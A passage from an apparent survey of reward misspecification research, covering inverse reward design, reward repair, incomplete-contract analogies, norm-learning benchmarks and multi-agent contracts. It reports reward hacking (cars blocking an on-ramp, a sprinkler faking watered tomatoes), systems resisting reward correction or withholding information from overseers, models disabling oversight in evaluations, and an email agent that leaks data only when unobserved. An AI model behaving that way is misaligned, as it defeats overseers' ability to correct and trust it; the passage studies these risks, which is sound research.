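Multiplying evidence is also risky when the model of the designer is wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Suppose a method based on her words gives toast a probability of 99%, cake one in 100,000, and some third food about 1%. A method based on her habits gives the same numbers with toast and cake swapped. Multiplying them gives the third food about 83%, although neither method favoured it. The paper proposes falling back on a broader set of rewards, including ones that lead to behaviour in between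 what the two sources suggest. The drawback is that the robot learns less from sources that were right.

### Choosing the question

Separate rewards still show only what Alice thinks is best on each map. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Sören Mindermann, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Hadfield-Menell wanted to know how she ranks the alternatives. In their example, she designs an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights until the assistant picks the right ticket, a $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalize overnight flights.

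The system then offers her two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, because avoiding an overnight flight is worth $3 to her and the daytime ticket costs only $2 more. She wants neither ticket, but the system can infer from her choice that avoiding an overnight flight is worth at least $2 to her, which it couldn't learn from her finished reward.

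To choose a query, the system scores each possible set of rewards $Q$ by how much it expects to learn from her answer $\tilde{w}$, given the earlier answers $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\text{MI}(Q) = \mathcal{H}[\tilde{w} \mid Q, \mathcal{D}] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[\mathcal{H}[\tilde{w} \mid Q, r^*]\big]$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the system's uncertainty about her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain given her true reward, because people sometimes answer inconsistently. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to Alice minding overnight flights and not minding them, and a 90% probability to her answering in line with her preference. The first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.47, so the query provides an expected 0.53 bits of information about her reward. If the two rewards led to equally good tickets, she would pick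 at random regardless of her preference, both terms would be 1 bit, and the query would provide no information.

There are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100, so Mindermann and colleagues add one reward at a time, always the one that raises the score most. This takes about 500 evaluations. They also solve the planning problems for the whole pool beforehand so that Alice doesn't have to wait. In a second kind of query, she sets one or a few weights while the system fixes the rest at informative values.

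They tested the method on ticket buying, with 100 flights described by 20 features each, and on navigation in a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Large queries did better at first, because a designer who can choose from everything quickly identifies the best behaviour. But after about five queries, even small sets chosen at random led to less regret in new environments than plain IRD. Choosing the queries actively did better still, and the one-at-a-time shortcut performed as well as a search over 10,000 random queries.

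The method could also recover true rewards with hundreds of interactions between features while asking only about simple linear rewards. When the researchers had the system assume that the true reward was linear, it ended up with little uncertainty about the reward but still performed badly, because more questions don't help much when the system's assumptions exclude the right answer.

All the answers came from a simulated designer who behaved exactly as the inference assumed, including the error rate. A person might find it much harder to choose among five reward functions than between two, and the simulation did not include this difference. Like plain IRD, the method learns nothing about lava unless the system shows Alice a map with lava on it.

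He and Dragan (2021) do roughly that in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. Their system chooses the next environment, again by expected information, and the designer writes or revises a reward for it. They tested this on a simulated car merging into the leftmost lane, with 14 robotics experts as designers. The resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards written for random environments or for the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

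The system can only propose environments from a set the developers supply. If that set contains no lava, the designer still won't see any before deployment. He and Dragan acknowledge that their method works best when the set covers everything the robot will meet, and that producing realistic sets remains an open problem.

### Repairing a reward that fails where it was written

All methods that build on IRD assume that the written reward works reasonably well in the environment it was written for, but often it doesn't. In one benchmark, a designer wants traffic to flow and rewards the average speed of all vehicles. The self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp so that traffic already on the highway can go fast. Under IRD, the blocked ramp would count as evidence of what the designer wanted.

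Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop this assumption. They write the true reward as the proxy plus a correction, $r = \tilde{r} + g$, which is always possible, and train a neural network to learn $g$. They also need a reference policy, which can be far from optimal. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
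2. Run both this policy and the reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better, for many pairs with one run from each.
4. Refit $g$ to all the answers so far.

The usual way to fit such answers assumes that the chance of preferring one run grows with its advantage in total reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the loss for this $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ and add two penalties. With $g(\tau)$ as the total correction over a run $\tau$, their loss is

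$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\tilde{r}+g) \;+\; \lambda_1 \underset{\text{proxy right}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2 \underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

The first penalty discourages changes where the proxy already ranked the pair correctly. The second applies where the proxy ranked the pair wrongly. The network could fix such a mistake by raising the score of the better run or lowering the score of the worse one, and the penalty favours lowering because otherwise the system tends to copy the reference policy. In a tomato-watering benchmark, the reference policy waters only three of the tomatoes. Without the penalties, the system learned to assign reward to watering those three and didn't search for the rest. Both penalties weaken as answers accumulate.

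This can work quickly, but it can also get stuck. Suppose the written reward ranks four plans A, D, C, B from best to worst, and the reference policy follows B. The system tries A, learns that B is better, and lowers A's score below B's. It then tries D. If D is the best plan, one comparison has repaired the reward. But if C is the best and D is only better than B, the next comparison matches the written reward, so the system changes nothing and never tries C.

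Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, assuming error-free answers about every relevant pair. They also prove a stronger guarantee for a version that explores more widely, but it was impractical in their main benchmarks.

The four benchmarks were traffic, tomatoes, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. In all four, the repaired reward led to better behaviour than the reference policy, and the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone. In nine repeated runs, it was significantly better than every alternative at some point in every benchmark except traffic. A randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well, probably because the comparison only has to show where the proxy goes wrong.

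The answers were simulated, and each round needed many of them: 361 for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for lockdowns (though the lockdown comparisons involve only 158 different runs). Performance in the tomato world fell when the researchers made the answers much noisier, so that a pair that had been judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly 75% of the time. Repair failed there when the starting reward was random. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the behaviour worse, so the correction hadn't removed the risk of overoptimization.

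### When a language model writes the first draft

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method that adds a correction to a starting reward and doesn't use a reference policy. The starting reward is written by hand, learned from demonstrations, or generated by GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote five reward functions as code from a description of the task, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. On simulated manipulation tasks, starting from the GPT-5 reward gave the highest success rate and the fastest learning. On a walking task with a four-legged robot, learning was faster with the hand-written reward.

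Mistaken answers do less damage when the robot starts from a reasonable first draft of the reward. With 10% of answers wrong on a button-pressing task, the robot succeeded 91.3% of the time when it started from GPT-5's reward, compared with 16.0% when it learned from preferences alone. With 15% wrong, the figures were 48.7% and 2.3%. Cao and colleagues also had five volunteers answer 400 comparisons on a window-opening task. The robot again learned faster with a first draft, this time a hand-written one.

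But their method performed poorly on the reward-hacking benchmarks. It compares runs of the current policy with each other, and in the tomato world all the runs head for a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered. People prefer the runs that water a few tomatoes on the way, so the system learns to value those tomatoes but gets no evidence about the others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the method did well on the robot tasks because the written rewards there already led towards the goal.

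Language models can also revise the reward. The 2025 survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* describes Text2Reward, a system in which non-experts watch the trained robot and say what it did wrong, and the model rewrites the reward code. Other systems generate several rewards, train a policy on each and keep the best performer. This saves the designer work, but someone still has to decide what counts as performing best, and that measure can leave things out too.

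*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The robot uses a person's demonstrations to work out which features she taught well and which she neglected, while the language model estimates which are irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, starts afresh on the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks her to compare two trajectories and explains which features to focus on. In simulation, with few questions, this starting point performed up to 30.8% better than the standard approach. In a user study, the starting point and the explanations each helped people convey their preferences, and combining them helped more. The weak point is probably the list of irrelevant features. If the language model wrongly includes a feature, the explained questions can't correct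 the mistake, because the robot treats the answers as evidence about the neglected features only.

### What the methods ask of people

| Method | The person's job | Who did it in the tests | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratner and colleagues | Write a reward for each environment | Online participants | The same mistake affects several rewards |
| Mindermann and colleagues | Choose between rewards, or set a few weights | Simulated designers | The training environment lacks a feature |
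| He and Dragan | Write rewards for proposed environments | Robotics experts and simulated designers | The developers' set lacks a situation |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Compare runs with a reference policy | Simulated labellers | The better plan never comes up for comparison |
| Cao and colleagues | Compare short clips of behaviour | Five volunteers, otherwise simulated labellers | The first draft leads away from the goal |
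| Merker and colleagues | Give demonstrations, then compare trajectories | Study participants and simulated people | A relevant feature is marked irrelevant |

Comparing two runs takes less expertise than setting weights, but each answer carries at most one bit of information, which is why the number of comparisons runs into the thousands. Comparisons can also capture something the written reward omits. In the lockdown benchmark, the proxy covers health and the economy but not the political cost of restrictions, and changing the weights would not add that cost directly. A labeller who prefers the run with lighter restrictions can give evidence of it without naming it, as long as she notices the difference.

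## Incomplete contracts as a model of misspecified rewards

A designer will leave things out of the reward however many questions the system asks her, because she can only answer questions about situations that somebody has thought of. Lawyers and economists have studied the same problem in contracts for decades. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) used that work to explain why rewards have gaps and to argue that writing better rewards can't be the whole solution.

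### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that states what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. A court could enforce it by awarding damages, or a group of traders could enforce it by refusing to deal with anyone who breaks a promise. If anyone could write a complete contract, an agent pursuing only her own interests would do exactly what the principal wants. A reward function has the same form, since it assigns a number to each action in each state, and the complete contract corresponds to the true reward.

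Real contracts fall short even when they look complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, at a price of $200. The buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but the contract mentions neither. They list the reasons economists have found for such gaps and pair each with a reason for gaps in rewards:

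| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every circumstance | Nobody can foresee every circumstance, which leads to negative side effects |
| Working out and drafting terms is expensive | Engineering and design are expensive |
| Courts can't verify some facts, or the parties can't describe them clearly | Known techniques can't implement some rewards |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
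| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designer expects a third party to fill the gap |
| One side gains by keeping quiet | The designer hides information from the learner, or a system protects its current reward |

Economists call a fact "non-contractible" if a contract can't usefully depend on it. A firm may want to pay for good judgement, but if no outsider could tell whether an employee showed any, nobody can enforce a promise to pay for it. The counterpart in machine learning is a learning problem that nobody knows how to solve, even if the designer knows exactly what she wants.

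People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose when they expect to know more later. A designer faces this choice in deciding whether to release a system now with a rough reward or wait until she has learned more.

The last row is the loosest match, as the authors acknowledge, because people don't bargain with machines over rewards. In contracting, a seller who knows of a problem may avoid raising it because asking about it would reveal what she knows. In the closest machine learning parallel, designers sometimes hide information from a learner to help it perform better on new data. The authors also imagine a more advanced system that expects a human to rewrite its reward and withholds information to prevent this.

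"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Some rewards, like some contracts, are just badly written, but careful work wouldn't remove every gap. Economists therefore look for the best incomplete contract, and the paper proposes that AI researchers look for the best incomplete reward. The argument is by analogy and doesn't show how much the gaps matter. A gap is harmless if the system never reaches the situation it concerns, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later tried to prove when gaps do harm.

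*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models. A complete contract with a chatbot would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and response.

### Rewarding what can be measured

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that incentives matter even for a machine that starts with no desires of its own, because a conflict begins as soon as the written reward differs from what the human wants. Each can then gain at the other's expense. They call a system weakly strategic if it does no more than pursue its written reward, as the box-moving robot does. A strongly strategic system would also rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

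For weakly strategic systems, the most useful result is probably Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 result on multitasking. When an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may serve the school better, even though it removes an effective incentive to raise test scores.

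Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car, which is easy to reward for speed but not for consideration toward other drivers. Suppose the true reward for a trip is the minutes the car saves minus the minutes it delays others, and the car's sensors detect only a third of that delay. The designer can choose how much weight to give speed.

| Driving style | Minutes saved | Delay to others | True reward | Proxy, speed weight 1 | Proxy, speed weight 0.5 | Proxy, speed weight 0.1 |
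|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | −2 | 6 | 1 | −3 |
| Brisk | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Timid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weight of 1 on speed matches the true value of a saved minute, but it makes the car drive aggressively, and the true reward is −2. Halving the weight makes the car drive briskly and raises the true reward to 3. Any weight between 1/6 and 3/4 does the same, and below 1/6 the car becomes timid. The designer can't find the right weight for speed by considering speed alone, which is why the authors warn against optimizing the parts of a task separately or one after another.

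The lesson needs some adjustment for machines. Only the ratio of the weights affects the car, so tripling the weight on measured delay would work just as well as cutting the weight on speed. An employer can't do this so freely, because pay that depends on an unreliable measure exposes the employee to bad luck, for which she will want compensation. A machine that maximizes its average reward needs no such compensation. But putting a large weight on a poor sensor is risky, because it strengthens the car's incentive to cause its delays where the sensor can't detect them.

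The fixed salary carries over to machines even less well. It works for teachers because most of them want to teach well anyway. If a machine gets the same reward for everything it does, the reward doesn't favour good behaviour over bad, so removing the incentive helps only if something else, such as earlier training, has given the machine sensible habits.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also builds on Holmström and Milgrom's result, and argues that AI alignment is unusually well suited to it because the structure of the performance measure is transparent.

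### Selling the firm to the agent

When a contract can't cover every decision, someone needs the authority to make the remaining ones. In the economics of incomplete contracts, joint profit is highest when ownership goes to the party whose uncontracted decisions affect it more. Suppose a shop makes a profit of 100, and its manager could raise this to 130 through effort that no contract could describe and that would cost her 20. On a fixed salary, she has no reason to make the effort. If she keeps her salary but pays the owner 105 for the right to the profit, she makes the effort, and she and the owner each end up 5 better off.

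For a machine, "selling the firm to the agent" would mean giving it the true reward, which nobody can write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a weaker version, in which the machine's reward also depends on the wider results of its work. For example, the designer of a system that tags photographs on a social network could reward it for the size of the network, advertising revenue and success in recruiting staff, and penalize it for bad publicity. They think that when Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, it probably did damage on all of these measures, so a reward that included them would have given the system some incentive to avoid the mistake.

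This has two problems. Revenue changes for thousands of reasons, so it gives very little evidence about any one tag. The company's interests are also an incomplete proxy for its users' interests, so a system aligned with the company's interests would have the same gap.

### Systems that can resist correction

In 2018, the authors called the lessons for strongly strategic systems more speculative because nobody knew whether such systems would ever exist. Such systems look less remote now. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) cites evaluations in which models with goals and tools tried to disable their oversight mechanisms.

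Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice. Suppose an employee can spend 3 to find out which project suits her best, and would gain 10 from carrying it out. If her boss never interferes, the search is worth 7 to her. If the boss knows enough to overrule her 80% of the time, her expected gain falls to 2, so searching would leave her 1 worse off and she doesn't do it. The boss may therefore do better by staying uninformed, which amounts to a credible promise not to interfere.

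Models of human control usually have the machine predict human interventions from past ones. Aghion and Tirole's result suggests that the machine's beliefs about what the human knows, and its incentive to inform her, also matter. A robot in the off-switch game might leave the switch alone but withhold information she needs to use it well. The employer's solution of staying uninformed seems poor for dangerous systems, because it limits the problems an overseer can catch.

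Costly signalling can reveal what an agent is like. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, employers can't see ability directly. Suppose they pay 10 more to people with a degree, and the effort of getting one is equivalent to losing 6 for able people and 14 for everyone else. Able people gain 4 by getting a degree and the rest would lose 4, so only able people get one, and employers can identify them by it even if it teaches them nothing.

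Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a badly aligned machine loses more from human correction than a well-aligned one, because the human's choice differs more from its own. A machine's willingness to ask for human input could therefore be a sign of alignment. But a misaligned machine could learn to ask often about decisions where it has little to lose and act alone on the others, so a designer would have to check what it asks about as well as how often it asks.

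Renegotiation becomes necessary when new information shows that the original agreement was wrong. A client who orders a brick wall and then discovers that she needs a glass one has to pay the builder to switch, and the first contract determines how much. A strongly strategic machine might need similar compensation. If it expects 100 under its current reward, and a corrected reward would lead to behaviour worth only 60 under the current reward, it loses 40 by accepting the change. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" recommends writing the first reward with later corrections in mind. It also notes that earlier researchers doubted whether anyone could build a powerful system that would neither resist such changes nor manipulate people over them. It suggests that uncertainty about the reward might help.

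### Implied terms

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" treats the legal side of contracts as more important than any of these economic results. It returns to the example of the robot and the vase, but replaces the robot with a hired mover. Her contract pays her for each box. It doesn't mention vases, because there were none in the room when she signed it, but she still walks around one that appears later.

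She does so because her contract includes implied terms, which are obligations that law and custom add to the written agreement. If she breaks the vase, the owner may deduct its value from her pay, fire her or warn other customers, and she may feel ashamed. Implied terms also protect her, since she would not have to finish the job if the owner locked her out. Both can sign a contract they know is incomplete because they can roughly predict how a court or their neighbours would fill the gaps.

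"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that a robot also needs help from outside its reward function. It doesn't propose building a community's norms into the robot, which it considers as impossible as writing a complete contract. A rule against breaking vases would be wrong if the robot were carrying boxes of medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed and nobody cared about the vase. The rule might be right again if the vase were sacred and the patients believed that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. A general instruction to disturb the surroundings as little as possible has the same problem.

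They want a machine that can work out how the people concerned would judge an action, whatever their norms are. This differs from learning preferences, which belong to individuals, because norms emerge from how a group's members respond to each other. Someone's preference for walking around the vase may itself come from how she expects others to react.

More recent attempts to write principles for language models fall somewhere between these two approaches. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how Anthropic's constitution for its models contrasts rules, which are predictable but can't cover every situation, with judgement, which can adapt. A constitution that favours judgement should cope better when norms change, but the model would still need some way to learn the local norms.

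### Where the analogy is weak

Unlike the robot, the mover has a wage, a reputation and feelings. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" accepts that penalties such as damages and lost business would be hard to transfer to machines. It relies instead on people's tendency to punish themselves as well. Adam Smith described this as seeing one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator", and developmental psychologists have found that children as young as two or three understand that rules can depend on context. A machine could have something similar if its designer made it subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it predicted that the community would judge an action wrongful.

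Suppose the robot loses 0.2 points by detouring around the vase and 5 points for a wrongful action. In an ordinary house, it estimates a 90% chance that people would condemn breaking the vase. The expected penalty is 4.5 points, so it takes the detour. In the medical emergency, it estimates a 2% chance. The expected penalty is 0.1 points, so it takes the direct path and breaks the vase. The penalty for a wrongful action is the same in both cases, and the robot behaves differently only because it judges the situations differently.

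But the designer still has to choose the robot's penalty of 5, whereas the mover's penalty depends on the price of the vase and the value of her reputation. If taking the detour meant missing a deadline and losing 6 points in total, the robot would break the vase in the ordinary house as well.

It is also unclear whether training could reliably install such a penalty. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model to expect a penalty for violating a norm if someone notices. In their example, an email agent that is supposed to keep private messages private forwards none while people review its traffic, but forwards some to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops. Training can't distinguish this agent from one that always complies, because the two behave identically whenever anyone is scoring them. Hidden tests don't solve the problem,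 because someone is scoring the agent during those too.

They also argue that the threat of exclusion restrains people because they have a lasting interest in future cooperation, but a trained model has no such interest and loses nothing when it is retrained or replaced. This supports what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede about external penalties, and it makes their internal penalty look less reliable.

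It doesn't refute the proposal, though. Baum and colleagues argue that tests of behaviour can't rule out conditional compliance, and that repeatedly training against the failures people catch selects for not being caught. But they accept that training may still produce a model that always complies. Their argument also concerns norms that a model learns from scored behaviour. A planner that explicitly subtracts a penalty would do so whether or not anyone was watching, as long as it predicted what people would think of the action rather than whether they would find out.

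Baum and colleagues propose a separate layer of software that makes forbidden actions unavailable. They accept that it can cover only prohibitions that someone can list, and that norms needing case-by-case interpretation would still depend on human oversight and something like good character. The vase example involves such a norm, because no list could cover every fragile object and every emergency.

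Norms can also conflict. In hard cases the mover can ask a lawyer or go to court, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left open whether machines would need institutions of their own. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that machines will need them, and call for institutions that can tell AI agents what conduct is acceptable quickly enough to be useful. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that the machine consider what the affected people would agree to. It could then infer that a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles no longer applies once the emergency is over.

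Neither proposal specifies whose norms count when the owner of the vase and the patients belong to different communities. A machine that accurately identifies norms will also identify unjust ones, and the contract analogy gives it no reason to disobey them.

### Rules with no obvious purpose

A machine that learns norms by watching people will see many that seem pointless. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, which also predates the MIT group, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. By this definition, speed limits are important rules and dress codes are silly ones, even if dress codes mean a lot to the people who follow them.

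Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows on nine foraging trips, and the men used nine of them. A machine that inferred the purpose of these practices from the results might keep the straight shafts and drop the smoked feathers. But the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers faces mockery and doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

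To explain why groups might keep such rules, the researchers simulated groups of 100 agents who meet in pairs. In each meeting, one agent is the potential victim of a rule violation and the other is a bystander. Some agents always punish violations and the rest never do. The potential rule-breaker obeys if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 when it is obeyed and loses 1 when it is broken. Silly rules don't affect the victim's payoff. Punishers lose a small amount at every meeting by signaling that they punish, and any agent can leave the group for a payoff of zero.

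Apart from that cost, belonging is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers. Members can't observe this share directly, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet. Silly rules give them more meetings to learn from. The researchers kept the expected number of important meetings the same. At a density of 0.9, nine meetings in ten concern a silly rule, so members see ten bystanders for every important meeting instead of one.

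When members already know the share of punishers, this extra information is worth nothing and the rules are only a burden. If a punisher loses 0.02 per meeting and the density is 0.95, the punisher loses 0.4 for every important meeting. With 60% punishers, a victim gains only 0.2 on average from an important meeting. In simulations with the same loss per meeting, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while groups with few kept their members.

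Members of the stable groups started with beliefs equivalent to having met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. To simulate a shock to members' confidence in the group, the researchers replaced these numbers with 1.2 and 0.8. Members still estimate that 60% of the group are punishers, but meeting one non-punisher now reduces the estimate to 40% instead of 59%, and a few unlucky meetings can drive people out of a group that is still worth belonging to. With silly rules that took little effort to follow, at a density of 0.9, about 75% of groups survived for 250 rounds (each the equivalent of one important meeting per member), with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before they stabilized.

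The researchers then reduced the true share of punishers to 40%, so that members would do better to leave. Groups with many silly rules broke up after a few rounds, and the others took considerably longer. The silly rules helped members notice that the important rules no longer protected them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine should expect silly rules to vary arbitrarily from place to place, and important ones to vary only when something causes them to. When it can't follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. They also wonder what would happen if large numbers of machines ignored silly rules. If self-driving cars did so, human drivers might lose evidence about whether anyone still enforces the important rules.

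The simulation shows when silly rules can be useful to a group. It doesn't show that real groups have them because they are useful, and it leaves out how groups choose their rules or why anyone is willing to punish. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) addresses part of this by studying agents trained with reinforcement learning, and finds that silly rules help them learn to enforce rules and comply with them.

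### Can current models read norms?

The 2018 proposals assumed that machines could detect social sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust, which no machine could then do. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* calls this ability normative competence. Two papers from late 2026, by Johns Hopkins University teams that include Gillian Hadfield, tested it in language models. Both used arbitrary norms so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training.

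*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place with five to nine scripted agents who are subject to a hidden norm. The 50 norms include which door to use, which direction to walk in, and how to form a zigzag queue. When anyone violates the norm, a red X marks them for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and must then complete tasks in new situations without ever violating it.

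Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, completed the tasks 96% of the time, but only 55.3% of the time without violating a norm. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, which rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. In this setting, then, the models' main difficulty is discovering norms, and they mostly follow the ones they know. People scored 88%, but that figure counts only the best participant for each norm, so it shows that the tasks are possible, not how well a typical person does.

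The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol mistakenly treated keeping a distance from members of other groups as a rule. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, and dropped it only after receiving a penalty itself. This is worrying because a robot that learned this way would have to break a vase before learning to avoid breaking them. Training helped a little, raising a small model's score on norms it hadn't seen before from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

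*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used a subtler sanction. A small language model joins a group of two others that discuss difficult exam questions. The group shares its reasoning only with those who follow its norm, such as including a certain symbol or writing "brimble" instead of "because". Anyone else gets the reply "No response." Newcomers with only a memory of past discussions mostly failed to learn the 48 norms tested, even when they ran on a frontier model. Adding a component that rewrites the newcomer's drafts to fit the norm helped a lot, though unevenly.

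The researchers then gave individual group members habits that nobody enforced, such as writing in lower case. The newcomers copied these habits along with the norm, and the ones that followed the norm best also copied the most. They kept copying even when it hurt their performance. When answers were limited to 200 words and the habits included opening with a sonnet, the strongest model's accuracy and norm-following each fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when it puts them at a disadvantage.

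One version of the rewriting component asks a model to make the draft consistent with the other members' messages, so some copying is expected. Versions designed to compare accepted messages with rejected ones also copied the habits, but less often.

Li and colleagues found much less of this problem. When they gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never treated it as the norm, and its success rate stayed at 100% for six of the eight norms they tested. The difference may come from the sanctions. A red X shows exactly who did wrong and when, whereas silence leaves the newcomer to work out what was missing. Most sanctions between people are closer to silence, but models' training data contains far more about vases than about zigzag queues, so these results probably underestimate how well models handle common norms.

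### Contracts between machines

Machines can also make contracts with each other. In *Get It in Writing: Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell studied agents that each pursue their own reward and do badly as a group. This paper came from the Algorithmic Alignment Group, unlike the 2018 papers. The group also released a software library for such contracts.

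A prisoner's dilemma shows how the contracts work. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and that an agent who defects while the other cooperates gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other does, each agent does better by defecting, so both end up with 1. Now suppose they sign a binding contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 3. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from defecting, since two defectors' payments cancel out. Both agents now do best by cooperating, so signing raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 3.

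In the general version, one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what happens, and the others accept or reject it. The researchers proved that if everyone can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, the agents reach the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, where no agent would gain by changing its own strategy at any point in the game. The proposer must leave the others at least as well off as they would be without a contract but can keep the rest, so it gains by making the total as large as possible. The outcome may still be very unequal. In the example, the proposer could add a fee of almost 2 and keep nearly 5 of the 6 points.

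Learning to use contracts is harder than the theorem suggests. An agent that hasn't yet learned how to behave under a good contract gets nothing from signing it, and may learn to reject it. The researchers therefore train the agents under many different contracts first, then let them negotiate. They tested this with groups of two, four and eight agents in two single-move games and three simulations, of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Contracts led the agents to cooperate where agents training separately did not. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024), the journal version, describes the training method as an answer to this exploration problem.

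These contracts resolve conflicts between agents, assuming that each agent's own reward is correct. If the rewards are incomplete proxies, the agents will cooperate efficiently towards goals that still leave out whatever the rewards left out. The agents also cannot break a contract, so the questions about enforcement that take up much of contract law don't arise in the model.

Some real systems come close to this. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement's terms automatically. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) warns that they offer AI agents a shortcut to many objectives, since an agent could use them to raise money, buy services and hire people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes agents that look for mutually beneficial deals, and cautions that AI negotiators without this aim could escalate a minor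 trade dispute into threats of sanctions and cyberattacks.

Automatic enforcement also leaves no court to fill gaps in the contract. A smart contract for the peas would release the $200 on delivery even if they were rotten, unless someone had remembered to write an exception for that into the program.

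## When optimizing an incomplete objective leaves the principal worse off

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer loses out because strong rewards for measurable work pull effort away from everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, both at Berkeley at the time, modeled the same problem with a machine in place of the employee. They looked for conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy for long enough, by any method, leaves the principal worse off overall.

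Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives an informal example. A person writes down a ranking of coffee drinks, and a robot uses it to buy beans, choose brewing techniques and mix ingredients. To save money for fancier equipment, the robot starts buying from black-market producers who damage the environment. The switch counts as an improvement because the ranking covers neither the law nor the environment. The person ends up worse off, because slightly better coffee isn't worth the damage. Hadfield-Menell attributes such outcomes to the combination of a proxy that leaves something out, goals that all draw on the same resources, and improvements that are each worth less than the one before.

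### The model

The state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_L)$. Each number measures one attribute that the principal cares about, such as the taste of her coffee or the health of a forest. Her true utility $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so she prefers more of each, other things equal.

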